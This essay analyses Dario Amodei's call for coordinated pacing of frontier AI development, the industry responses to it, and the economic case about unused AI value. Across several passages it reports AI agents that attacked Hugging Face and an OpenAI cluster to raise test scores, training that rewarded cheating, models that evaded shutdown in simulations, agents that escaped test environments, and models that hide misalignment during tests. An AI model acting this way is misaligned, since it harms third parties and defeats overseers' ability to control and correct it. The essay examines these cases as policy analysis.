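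The essay went further than that reply because it addressed how fast companies improve their models as well as when they release them. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described Amodei as writing in a personal capacity, but Amodei also used the essay to commit Anthropic to the first step of his plan.

### The argument

Amodei does not number his premises. Set out in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

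1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them.
2. Within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.
3. An extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach "critical levels of capability", would greatly reduce the risk.
4. Companies should therefore improve capabilities more slowly.

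Amodei warns that recursive self-improvement, if unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", but he does not claim that anyone has measured the gap between capabilities and control. Researchers can track capabilities through tests and the length of tasks that models complete, but they have no comparable scale for control.

The events of the summer support his concern only in part. OpenAI took about ten days to notice that its agents were attacking other companies, but it had not applied to the test safeguards and monitoring software that it already had and that would have helped. A company can fix that kind of failure without slowing its research, although people in less of a hurry might make fewer such mistakes. There is stronger evidence that alignment itself is lagging. According to 黄 (2026), in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, Altman said that neither OpenAI nor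 any other lab had really solved the problem, even though he had commercial reasons to be reassuring.

### The 6-to-12-month forecast

Amodei worries that between about March and September 2027 a group of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has broken into and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. For comparison, the White House put the cost of NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, at about $10 billion.

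He called this "my worry", wrote that such a group "could" be capable of it, and gave no probability. For the forecast to come true, the agents would have to be much better at hacking and still badly aligned, their developer's safeguards would have to fail or be missing again, and the attack would have to continue after people noticed it.

Better hacking is the easiest of these to believe. The July agents had already taken complete control of one of Hugging Face's servers and of a research cluster at OpenAI. Gibson reported that, in the week before the essay, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold.

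It is harder to say whether alignment would stay as bad. Amodei holds it constant and increases only the capabilities, which is a reasonable way to show why the July incident mattered but is not a prediction. OpenAI had by then found some of the causes, including training that rewarded cheating, and had strong reasons to remove them. But more capable models may find new ways to cheat that their developers do not recognise.

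The July agents were also pursuing better test scores, and most of what they tried at Hugging Face failed. But they attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, for information that could not have raised their scores. So the pointlessness of an attack, such as building a worldwide botnet to improve a test score, is not much protection against it.

To be "persistent", a botnet would also need malware that spreads without further help from the agents, or agents that had copied themselves elsewhere. The July agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting those computers down. On 13 September, an interviewer from the American broadcaster CBS asked Amodei about a proposed law requiring an AI "kill switch". He replied that a powerful enough model could evade attempts to shut it down, and that Anthropic had seen this in simulations, according to 龙, in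 *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Behaviour in a simulation shows that a model may try to avoid shutdown, but not that it could survive outside its developer's servers.

The forecast therefore describes a plausible bad outcome, but the essay does not establish that it is likely. Amodei's argument does not depend on its being likely, since even a small chance of damage on that scale would justify some delay. He was calmer on television than the botnet passage might suggest. When asked whether this was a five-alarm fire, he called it a warning sign and said people did not need to panic that day or shut everything down.

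### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a six-month pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can now observe models doing all of these things, and he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

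This is a good answer for laboratory work. In 2023 nobody could have studied how 1,200 agents came to cooperate on a message board, because no such agents existed. It is a weaker answer to the signers of the 2023 letter, who mostly asked for shared safety protocols and outside audits. Those did not depend on having more capable models to study, and neither do several parts of Amodei's own plan, such as training outside evaluators, getting legal permission for companies to coordinate, and finding ways to verify what other countries are doing. Three years later, the employees who signed the July statement still had to write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier.

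Amodei names four areas of work for the extra time, which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises:

- **Operational excellence** means doing the routine work of safety properly. It includes monitoring agents, building secure sandboxes, and finding faults in training data and in the environments where models practise tasks.
- **Alignment** here means training models to behave well.
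- **Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei compares its possible use to an fMRI scan of the brain.
- **Testing and evaluation** means developing a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding real problems.

A year would probably allow much progress in operational excellence, where companies often know what to do but have failed to do it. Interpretability and the detection of hidden misalignment are open research problems, and nobody can promise results by a particular date. The four areas also affect one another. For example, if a model can recognise a test and behave well during it, researchers may need to look inside the model to find out whether their alignment training worked.

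Lifland, who favours a pause, thinks a year or two is much too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He does not expect researchers to work out with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI in that time, even if AI systems speed up safety research. He was replying to Amodei's November essay, but the objection applies to the September one too.

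The two claims are partly compatible. Amodei wrote in September that the extra time could "greatly reduce" the risk, which is a lower standard than making it very small. If two years of work cut a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 4 percent, Amodei would be right about the reduction and Lifland would be right that the remaining risk was far too high. They disagree mainly about how difficult alignment is, and the summer's events cannot settle that because the models involved were well short of superintelligence.

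There is also a question of how much companies would have to slow down to gain that much time. Suppose that models would reach a critical level in *T* years at the current pace, and that the aim is to gain *G* more years. Progress would then have to continue at

*T* / (*T* + *G*)

of its current pace. The table shows the result for three values of *T*.

| Time to the critical level at the current pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
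|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| 12 months | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 years | 75 percent | 60 percent |

If the critical level is the one in Amodei's botnet forecast, companies would have to cut their pace by at least half, and perhaps by four fifths. That is a much larger slowdown than the slight one he was willing to accept in 2025. He may have a later and more dangerous level in mind, in which case a milder slowdown would be enough. The calculation also assumes steady progress. If AI continues to speed up AI research, companies would have to hold back more and more to keep to the same pace.

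A delay of any length helps only if companies use it for safety work. Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its AI research computing power to safety in the July week it measured. If it postponed a training run and left that share unchanged, it would gain some time for its safety staff but little else. Amodei acknowledges this in general terms, writing that "we need to use the time it gives us wisely".

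Delay would also do harm, and Amodei takes that harm more seriously than many supporters of a slowdown do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He told CBS that his father died of hepatitis C when treatment cured about 40 percent of patients, and that a few years later a new drug raised the figure to about 95 percent. If AI can produce such cures sooner, people will die if it is delayed by a year or two. This was his main reason for rejecting a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. He said the ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs for good. He accepts a shorter delay because he thinks the risk it would reduce is worse than the harm it would do.

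Amodei gives another reason for slowing down that does not depend on the forecast or the botnet scenario. He writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that public deliberation takes time.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. He names METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as an example of a possible evaluator.

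The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, both during training and in finished models. An evaluator who watches the training can see whether the grader rewarded cheating and whether attempts became more common, rather than having to infer from the finished model's behaviour whether it learned to cheat. At OpenAI, the first signs of trouble appeared during training, about six weeks before the attack.

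Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, in risk reports and in model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. But Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The evaluators at Anthropic would therefore have desks, badges and laptops, and a contract allowing them to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Ball. In a post on X announcing the essay, Amodei described their access as permanent.

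He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The comparison fits better for access than for authority, because a bank supervisor represents a state agency that can order a bank to change its practices and penalise it if it refuses. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

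An evaluator with the right to publish has some power, since a bad report could drive away a company's customers or lead a government to act. But a report comes after the conduct it describes and has an effect only if somebody responds to it. Amodei has the evaluators verify, report and help to assess, but he does not give them the power to stop a training run.

In the CBS interview, Amodei suggested another use for the evaluators. He compared them to food inspectors, and when the interviewer asked whether inspectors could keep up with such a fast-changing technology, he answered that they could say what speed they were able to keep up with, and that this might become one factor in setting a limit. This was the closest he came in those days to explaining how anyone would choose the right pace. One difficulty is that a larger or better-equipped team of evaluators could keep up with faster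 progress without the models being any safer. But such a limit would at least prevent a company from moving so fast that nobody outside could tell what it was doing.

Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of them. It was the only part of the plan that bound anyone in September, and it did so only through Anthropic's own promise and a similar one that OpenAI made within hours. Both companies promised openness about their work, but either could have admitted the evaluators and kept training at the same pace.

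Amodei puts evaluators first because the other two steps depend on them. If several companies agree to slow down, each will want to know that the others are keeping their word. An evaluator inside each company could confirm that they are without passing trade secrets to a competitor.

### Coordination among companies in democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The slowdown would happen in this step. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to faster rivals, but if all of them slow down together, each can roughly keep its position.

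Amodei does not give a number for the limit, and it is not obvious what the number would measure. Governments could cap the computing power used for training, which is fairly easy to count, but developers also make models more capable by improving their methods, which the cap would not cover. Governments could instead limit the rise in test scores, but companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, and scores on any one test stop being informative once models get nearly everything right.

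The word "unchecked" suggests a different kind of rule, closer to Amodei's definition of pacing. A company would have to pass an inspection before moving to the next level of capability, however long that took. Huang interprets both Amodei and Altman this way. In his reading, every level would bring new safety requirements, and a company that could not show its model was under control could not continue training.

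Inspections could slow companies by very different amounts, whereas a speed limit would slow careful and careless companies equally. A company that passed each inspection in a week would hardly slow down, but one that could not demonstrate control might have to stop for years. Amodei did not choose clearly between the two approaches in September. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement as a separate principle added in Amodei's November essay.

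His remarks on television left the matter less clear. 龙 reports that he said companies should agree on safety standards for releases and perhaps on how often to release models. But the essay is about improving capabilities, and a rule on release timing would not limit what companies build for internal use.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle to the second step, because it restricts agreements among competitors, and an agreement to develop products more slowly might break it. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and asks the US government for a narrow waiver. He told CBS that companies should discuss the speed of releases only with the government present.

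### Coordination with authoritarian states

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei expects less of this step than of the others. He writes that governments should attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and should take the problem of verification seriously.

Verification is harder between countries because there may be no evaluators on site. Satellites can locate a large data centre and analysts can estimate how much electricity it uses, but neither method shows whether its computers are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Evaluators inside could find out, but a government that suspects foreign inspectors of spying has a strong reason to keep them out.

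If China does not slow down, American companies can slow down only until they lose their lead, so a twelve-month lead would give them at most twelve months. Amodei therefore wants the United States to widen its lead first so that it has room to slow down, whereas Altman puts more weight on common safety rules with China, according to 黄. Export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei has supported for years, are one way to widen the lead, because Chinese developers with fewer chips take longer to train large models. The controls may also make the third step harder, because the United States would be asking China to cooperate while restricting its supply of computing power.

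Amodei claims that coordinated pacing could provide the extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". The claim about commercial advantage is reasonable if every major competitor takes part, but the United States would keep its lead only if China also slowed down, whether by agreement or for lack of chips. 凤凰网's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026) reported that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu showed no sign of slowing and that the American lead was shrinking. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, and concludes that an international agreement is probably essential. Amodei makes such an agreement the third step of his plan, and says that some of the steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

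### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Other industry leaders responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that in the space of nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development, but their leaders' statements committed them to much less.

Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" on X. He also repeated his old warning that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is a greater danger than nuclear weapons. 张 reported in *死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Dario Amodei“全球放缓AI”呼吁* that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed to employee-level access for outside evaluators and to a coordinated slowdown. Musk's post is weak evidence of that, since he did not say which of Amodei's proposals he would adopt.

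Altman made the only specific promise. He agreed with Amodei about the need for pacing and pledged that OpenAI would also have "independent evaluators with employee-like access", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). This is Amodei's first step, and it would let outsiders observe OpenAI's work without slowing it. On the pace itself, Gibson reported that Altman told employees only that the company was considering slower development. Altman also told Fortune that it would be unwise for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given everything happening in AI safety. Delaying the listing might ease pressure from investors, but it would not require OpenAI to train models more slowly.

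Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, was the most guarded. He wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the "details need working through". Those details presumably included the limits that Amodei had left open. Hassabis did not promise evaluators or a slower pace.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, proposed a stricter test of whether the companies were serious about slowing down. He would believe them if Anthropic postponed its stock market listing or announced six months without pretraining, 凤凰网 reported. Amodei had offered neither by the time he went on stage at Dreamforce the following day.

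## Amodei at Dreamforce: a safety review and the 5 to 10 percent claim

Benioff began by asking Amodei about "the state of the AI industry and pacing", according to Stanciuc. Amodei answered with a comparison to car manufacturing, which Netzwoche's *Salesforce-Benioff interviewt Anthropic-CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) gives at length in German translation. He asked the audience to imagine running a car company that they believe has the best safety record in the industry. A competitor then has a safety incident, perhaps from a fault in the brakes or in production, and they are tempted to attack it and tell everyone that their own cars are the safe ones. Amodei thought it more responsible for them to check their own record first.

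"Let's look at our own record, right?" Amodei said, according to ABC7 San Francisco. He said Anthropic might not have had a "big high profile incident", but he was sure it was not perfect.

Amodei then said a company should first improve its own practices, recommit to transparency and invest more in safety. Next, it should bring the rest of the industry together to set standards for everyone. International cooperation would come last. He called this essentially the three-step plan from his essay, and said Anthropic had already committed to the first step and wanted to discuss the others with the industry.

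### A milder version of the essay

The plan sounded milder on stage than in the essay, where the first step is to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. At Dreamforce, Amodei talked mostly about companies examining themselves, and 정 (2026), in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, summarised the first step as a company's own checks. Any company can promise to review itself, even if it has no intention of letting outsiders look. However, 虎嗅网 lists resident outside evaluators as the first step. Amodei may have mentioned them elsewhere in the conversation, or the outlet may have added them from the essay.

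The stage remarks that reporters quoted leave out more of the second step than of the first. In writing, Amodei wanted companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the quoted remarks, he mentions only the standards.

The car comparison has the same gap. It supports a safety review but not pacing, because a manufacturer can inspect its brakes without designing its next engine more slowly. To argue for pacing, Amodei would have had to add that cars were getting much faster every year while their brakes stayed roughly the same. He also left out regulators, who can order a carmaker in the United States to recall a dangerous model. Amodei had proposed similar powers over AI models in June, but the carmaker in his comparison acts entirely voluntarily.

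Amodei did not name OpenAI, though 虎嗅网 thought it was obvious whom he meant. In its version of his comparison, the competitor's brakes fail during a road test, a detail missing from Netzwoche's translation. The road test would fit the Hugging Face attack better, since the attack began in OpenAI's testing. The comparison was a little generous to Anthropic, whose own agents had escaped from closed test environments, according to METR, although with less serious results.

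This helps to explain why Abril reported a renewed call for a slowdown, while LeMagIT reported only "a small door open" to one from the same conversation. Amodei came closest to addressing a slowdown when he told Benioff, in Kelly's paraphrase, that the industry needed a candid discussion about development timelines, and when he explained that pacing would not mean a halt.

Abril's reading is right if one takes the stage remarks together with the essay, as Amodei invited the audience to do by referring to his plan. LeMagIT's reading fairly describes what a manager who had not read the essay would have heard. LeMagIT also described Altman, Huang and Benioff as preferring self-regulation to legal constraints, and Benioff's later comments to ABC7 San Francisco fit that description. Asked about new laws, he called it "a very fluid moment" and said he thought there were already regulations around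 the models.

### What Amodei claimed

Benioff also asked what had surprised Amodei most. "It's been the pace of the progress," he answered, referring to the economic side as well as the technology. But he then said, according to 虎嗅网, that even if frontier models never improved again, businesses had so far obtained at most 5 to 10 percent of what the current generation could give them.

Most outlets paraphrased the figure, and their versions differ. RT en Español's *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), a Russian state broadcaster's account of a Bloomberg report, says Amodei claimed that people use only 5 to 10 percent of the potential of artificial intelligence. 정 similarly compares the value of AI in use with its whole potential. The potential of AI in general would include models that nobody has built yet, so such a figure would not help in deciding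 whether to slow down. 虎嗅网's version is narrower because it assumes that the models stop improving. Netzwoche's introduction to the interview supports the narrower reading, since it says companies barely use the potential of today's models.

On that reading, the claim concerns a fraction:

*f* = *V* / *P*

Here *V* is the value that people and firms currently get from AI in a year, and *P* is the value they would get in a year from the same models if everyone used them wherever it was worthwhile. Amodei put *f* between 0.05 and 0.10. Getting the remaining value depends on diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into the work of firms and people.

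He illustrated the claim with Anthropic's commercial chief, who follows the company's sales every day. The data is still in Salesforce, but instead of looking through dashboards, the executive now asks Claude for the week's ten largest deals and the ten Anthropic is most likely to lose. He then asks what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them.

These requests differ in difficulty. Any CRM program can sort deals by size, but identifying the deals at risk requires a forecast. To explain why deals have stalled, Claude has to read notes and correspondence and find a pattern in them. A sales manager might otherwise spend several days on that work or not do it at all. Amodei argued that models can already do all this, but that very few organisations understand how to build it into their work.

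The product for doing so was barely available. Salesforce (2026) launched the Claudeforce partnership with a plugin called Salesforce in Claude, which has 37 ready-made skills for salespeople, such as updating the list of deals in progress. According to Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026), only pilot customers could use it in August, and an open beta was due in September. The company says that a model without access to a firm's records is like "a genius who's never seen your deals". Before a salesperson can ask Claude anything useful, someone has to connect those records, decide what the model may read or change, and train the staff to use it.

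The example makes it plausible that adoption lags behind what models can do, but it doesn't show how large the lag is. 虎嗅网, 정 and RT en Español all report the 5 to 10 percent figure without a supporting survey or calculation, so it is best treated as an informed guess. Amodei is well placed to make one because Anthropic can see much of how businesses use Claude. He also had products to sell at Dreamforce, and the software buyers in the audience will probably want to buy more if they hear that they are missing at least nine tenths of the value.

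Amodei's surprise at the speed of economic progress is consistent with the 5 to 10 percent figure. The value firms get from AI could double every year and still be a small part of what the models offer, particularly if the models are also improving.

### How long the unused value would last

If firms have realised between 5 and 10 percent of the potential, the value of AI could grow by a factor of 1/*f*, or 10 to 20, without any better models. The time this takes depends on how fast the value grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year, the number of years is

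*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

With a doubling each year, value reaches 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times its starting level. It passes 10 times after about 3.3 years and 20 times after about 4.3. Other rates of growth give very different answers:

| Growth in value each year | Years to full potential from 10 percent | Years to full potential from 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 50 percent | 5.7 | 7.4 |
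| Doubling | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Tripling | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The last row is included because Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast. TechStory puts it at $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 to 10 billion for 2025. By May 2026 annual recurring revenue had reached $44 billion, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026). But Anthropic released much better models throughout those years, and it may have taken some business from competitors. If the world had only the models of September 2026, it would have neither source of growth. TechStory reported that Amodei warned against assuming such growth would continue.

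Use also seems to be growing fast. Benioff told investors in August that agents' use of Salesforce's applications had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’ As AI Drives CRM*). But he was counting agents' calls to the software. An agent may make dozens of calls to answer one question, and a badly designed agent will make more than a good one.

Growth at a constant rate is a simplification. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end, when only the reluctant firms and the awkward tasks remain. If value follows a logistic curve, which has this shape, and doubles in the first year, it would take 5.4 years to grow from 10 percent to 90 percent of the potential, or 6.9 years starting from 5 percent.

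Some of the potential may also never be worth realising. For example, a firm may find that connecting its old records to an AI model costs more than it saves. If half of the potential is out of reach for such reasons, growth is limited to a factor of 5 to 10. With a doubling each year, firms would reach that limit in 2.3 to 3.3 years.

Amodei wants companies to gain one or two extra years for safety work, and in most of these cases the unused value would last that long. If the value firms get from AI doubled each year, after two years it would be four times today's level, or 20 to 40 percent of what today's models could provide. Two years would come close to exhausting the supply only if value tripled each year or grew faster, and then the economy would be benefiting greatly from AI anyway.

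### Evidence from firms and workers

No survey measures Amodei's fraction, but several measure something related. In early August 2025, 9.7 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In *The State of AI in 2025*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

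The two conflict less than they seem to, because they measure adoption differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most firms are small. McKinsey surveyed managers, many of them at large companies, and counted a company as a user even if only one department had adopted AI. Its other results are closer to what Amodei was talking about. Only about a third of respondents said their organisation had begun to scale AI across the business, and 39 percent reported any effect on operating profit. Use had almost certainly spread further by September 2026, but wide but shallow adoption fits his claim well.

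Studies find that AI's effect on a worker's productivity depends heavily on the job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

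The programmers in METR's study used tools that are now far out of date, so the 19 percent figure is not a reliable description of agents in late 2026. Their mistake about their own speed matters more here, because it is a reason to distrust any estimate of *V* based on asking people how much AI helps them.

Such an estimate is still a rough check on Amodei's figure. In a survey from November 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that American workers who used generative AI thought it had saved them 5.4 percent of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent. If that was between 5 and 10 percent of the potential, full adoption would save 14 to 28 percent of all working hours, or roughly 6 to 11 hours in a 40-hour week. That would be a large saving, but not an absurd one for office work.

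But the starting figure must have risen since 2024, and the higher it is, the harder the claim is to believe. Suppose that by September 2026 AI was saving 3 percent of all working hours. Full adoption would then save 30 percent if Amodei's 10 percent figure is right and 60 percent if his 5 percent figure is. Anthropic's staff probably use Claude as thoroughly as anyone, but in August the company did not believe that its research was yet twice as fast, which would correspond to a saving of 50 percent. It is hard to see how hospitals, shops and building firms could save more than that with the same models.

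Hours saved are only one kind of value. A firm may also use AI for work it would never have paid a person to do, as Anthropic's commercial chief perhaps does when he has Claude examine every stalled deal. So this check does not rule out 5 percent, but 10 percent is easier to defend, and the true fraction could well be higher than either. If it were 25 percent, value could still grow fourfold without better models, and Amodei's argument would still hold, though by a smaller margin.

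### What a freeze in 2025 would have cost

All of this assumes that the models' abilities stay fixed, and the Remote Labor Index shows how much can change when they improve. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the index from 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. They gave each AI agent the same brief and files that the freelancer had received. Human judges then decided whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

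In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

If developers had stopped improving their models in October 2025, businesses could have spent the following year learning to use agents that finished one such project in 40. Because development continued, an agent available thirteen months later finished two in five, more than 16 times as many. On this measure, about a year of better models added roughly as much as Amodei expects from complete adoption, which would probably take several years. Someone who made his claim in October 2025 might have been right that firms were using a small part of what the models could do, but would still have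 badly underestimated the gains a freeze would prevent.

The comparison exaggerates the loss in some ways. An agent that fails to complete a project may still do half of it usefully, so the agents of 2025 were worth more than their score of 2.5 percent suggests. The researchers also chose whole projects that agents found very hard. A score that starts near zero can multiply many times over, unlike the value of AI to the economy. From 41.3 percent, the score can rise only by a factor of 2.4 before it reaches 100 percent.

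Amodei does not propose a freeze. If models had improved at half their actual speed after October 2025, the best score in November 2026 would have been the one they in fact reached about six and a half months into that period. That score would have been around 10 percent if it grew by the same proportion every month, and around 22 percent if it grew by the same number of points. Clients would have lost a good deal compared with 41.3 percent, but their agents would still have been at least four times as successful as those of the year before.

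### Whether the claim makes a slowdown affordable

Amodei used the figure to answer people who think a slowdown would cost too much. In 정's account, he said that pacing would not mean stopping development, and that the technology could keep spreading through the market because so little of its value is in use. 虎嗅网 concludes that companies that buy AI would have years of gains ahead even if the models stopped improving, and that developers could use that time for safety and alignment.

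The argument works if firms have a backlog of AI capability they have not yet put to use. Amodei was in effect telling the audience that this backlog is so large that a delay in new capability would barely affect what firms produce.

Whether that is right depends on what is holding firms back. If they lack connected data, trained staff or managers who know what to ask for, better models will not help much, and a slower pace might even make adoption easier because firms would not have to revise their plans every few months. Amodei and Benioff favoured this explanation at Dreamforce, where, according to RT en Español, both said that many companies were at an early stage and needed help to turn AI into business results. Benioff said that about 7,000 Salesforce employees were using internal tools connected to Anthropic's technology. Salesforce employs more than 70,000 people, so the tools had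 reached no more than about a tenth of staff even at a company that sells them. In CX Today's *Dreamforce 2025*, Benioff was already saying that people did not understand how Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, fitted into its products.

But firms may also hold back because the models are not good enough. A client has little use for an agent that fails on 39 projects out of 40, since checking its work takes longer than hiring a freelancer. When the agent succeeds on two in five, it starts to make sense to try it first. In such cases there is no backlog, because adoption becomes worthwhile only as the models improve, and delaying that improvement also delays adoption. Both explanations are surely true of some kinds of work. The first seems to fit sales reports, and the second seems to fit animation and architecture.

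The claim is weakest for the medical cures that Amodei cares about most, because he expects them to come from more capable models, not from wider use of current ones. He has also pointed out that a discovery takes years to turn into a treatment. As TechStory summarises his argument, researchers have to test the biology, companies have to manufacture the drug and regulators have to approve it. A slowdown would still make patients wait longer. If approval takes seven years, a drug that AI discovers in 2028 reaches patients in 2035. If a slowdown pushes the discovery to 2029, the drug reaches them in 2036. Patients lose the full year unless the drug would have had to wait in a queue for trials anyway.

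The 5 to 10 percent claim is a reasonable answer to the managers at Dreamforce, who wanted to know whether slower development would leave them with nothing new to gain. It supports a delay of a year or two much better than a long one, and it does not support a freeze. Even as an answer about business, it holds only if developers in general slow down, because the unused value belongs to customers, who can get it from any developer whose models are good enough.

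The calculation is different for a developer that slows down alone. If the value of AI doubles every year for two years and developers' revenue rises with it, the whole market becomes four times as large. A company that loses half its share of that market still doubles its revenue, but one that loses more than three quarters of its share earns less than when it started. Large customers can also switch suppliers easily. Salesforce itself promoted both Claude and Koa at the same keynote.

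In a February interview, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic found it hard to balance safety against commercial demands, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. At the time, Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and the company had not yet slowed anything down.

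## Huang's answer: safety as engineering, no new laws and maximum speed

Huang began answering Amodei the day before Dreamforce. On Monday 14 September, he was being interviewed at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast, when President Trump called. Huang put him on speakerphone, and they talked in front of the audience for about five minutes, according to 凤凰网.

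Trump told Huang, "The robots will not be taking over." Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reports that the president called the recent warnings a "hoax". Trump also said that the campaign against AI helped people who did not want the technology to succeed. He said these people might be political opponents, but "it could also be China". The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that he called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and criticised states that refused to permit them.

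Huang replied that Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. In the Chinese version of the exchange in 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋连番发声* (2026), he agreed with the president and said that "we" would not let a slowdown happen. He also promised that every industry, company and state would win in "the AI race of America".

In the rest of the interview Huang was more careful than Trump. He said that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic in protest, had shown "great courage", and that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", but thought a company should slow down or pause if its leaders believed they had lost control of their AI. He agreed with Trump about speed but much less clearly about the danger, since he would have no reason to give that advice if he thought the whole alarm was a hoax.

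### What he said at Dreamforce

Huang told Benioff the next day that safety comes first, then called it an engineering problem rather than a legal one. Сизов (2026), in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia*, gives the longest quotation from the interview, in Ukrainian translation. In it, Huang says that AI is complex but is ultimately a computing system that people design. Сизов contrasts this view with that of an OpenAI safety researcher who had described AI as a kind of "alien mind".

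Huang then advised companies not to release a product they are unsure of, which he called "a very obvious thing to do". He said a company should pace itself until it is confident that it is releasing something the market will value. He added that market forces already exist and said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." He said the choice between speed and safety is a false one because a company can have both. 凤凰网 reported that he also dismissed fears that AI would replace workers on a large scale as complete nonsense.

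Huang said "Run as fast as you can" at the end of this passage, and many reports left out his next sentence. In both Сизов's version and 华尔街见闻's, he added that a company should pause and get it right if it ever feels that it is out of control or that its product will not be safe. The "you" in these versions is a company that builds products. A few sentences earlier, he had spoken of "all the companies here", which meant Salesforce, Nvidia and the businesses in the hall, few of which train frontier models.

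In 虎嗅网's version, a company that does poor work paces itself while the industry as a whole runs as fast as it can. This quotation seems to be a loose summary, since neither of the longer versions mentions the industry at that point, but it is consistent with Huang's general view. A few days later he urged the development of AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). His advice was therefore for the whole industry, but it included a condition for pausing that the slogan omits.

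His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. AI systems are computing systems that people build, so making them safe is an engineering problem.
2. Engineers can make a system safe without developing it more slowly.
3. A company that is unsure of a product should not release it, and a company that has lost control should pause.
4. Markets and existing law punish companies whose products are unsafe.
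5. Governments therefore need no new laws, and the industry needs no common slowdown.

### Safety as an engineering problem

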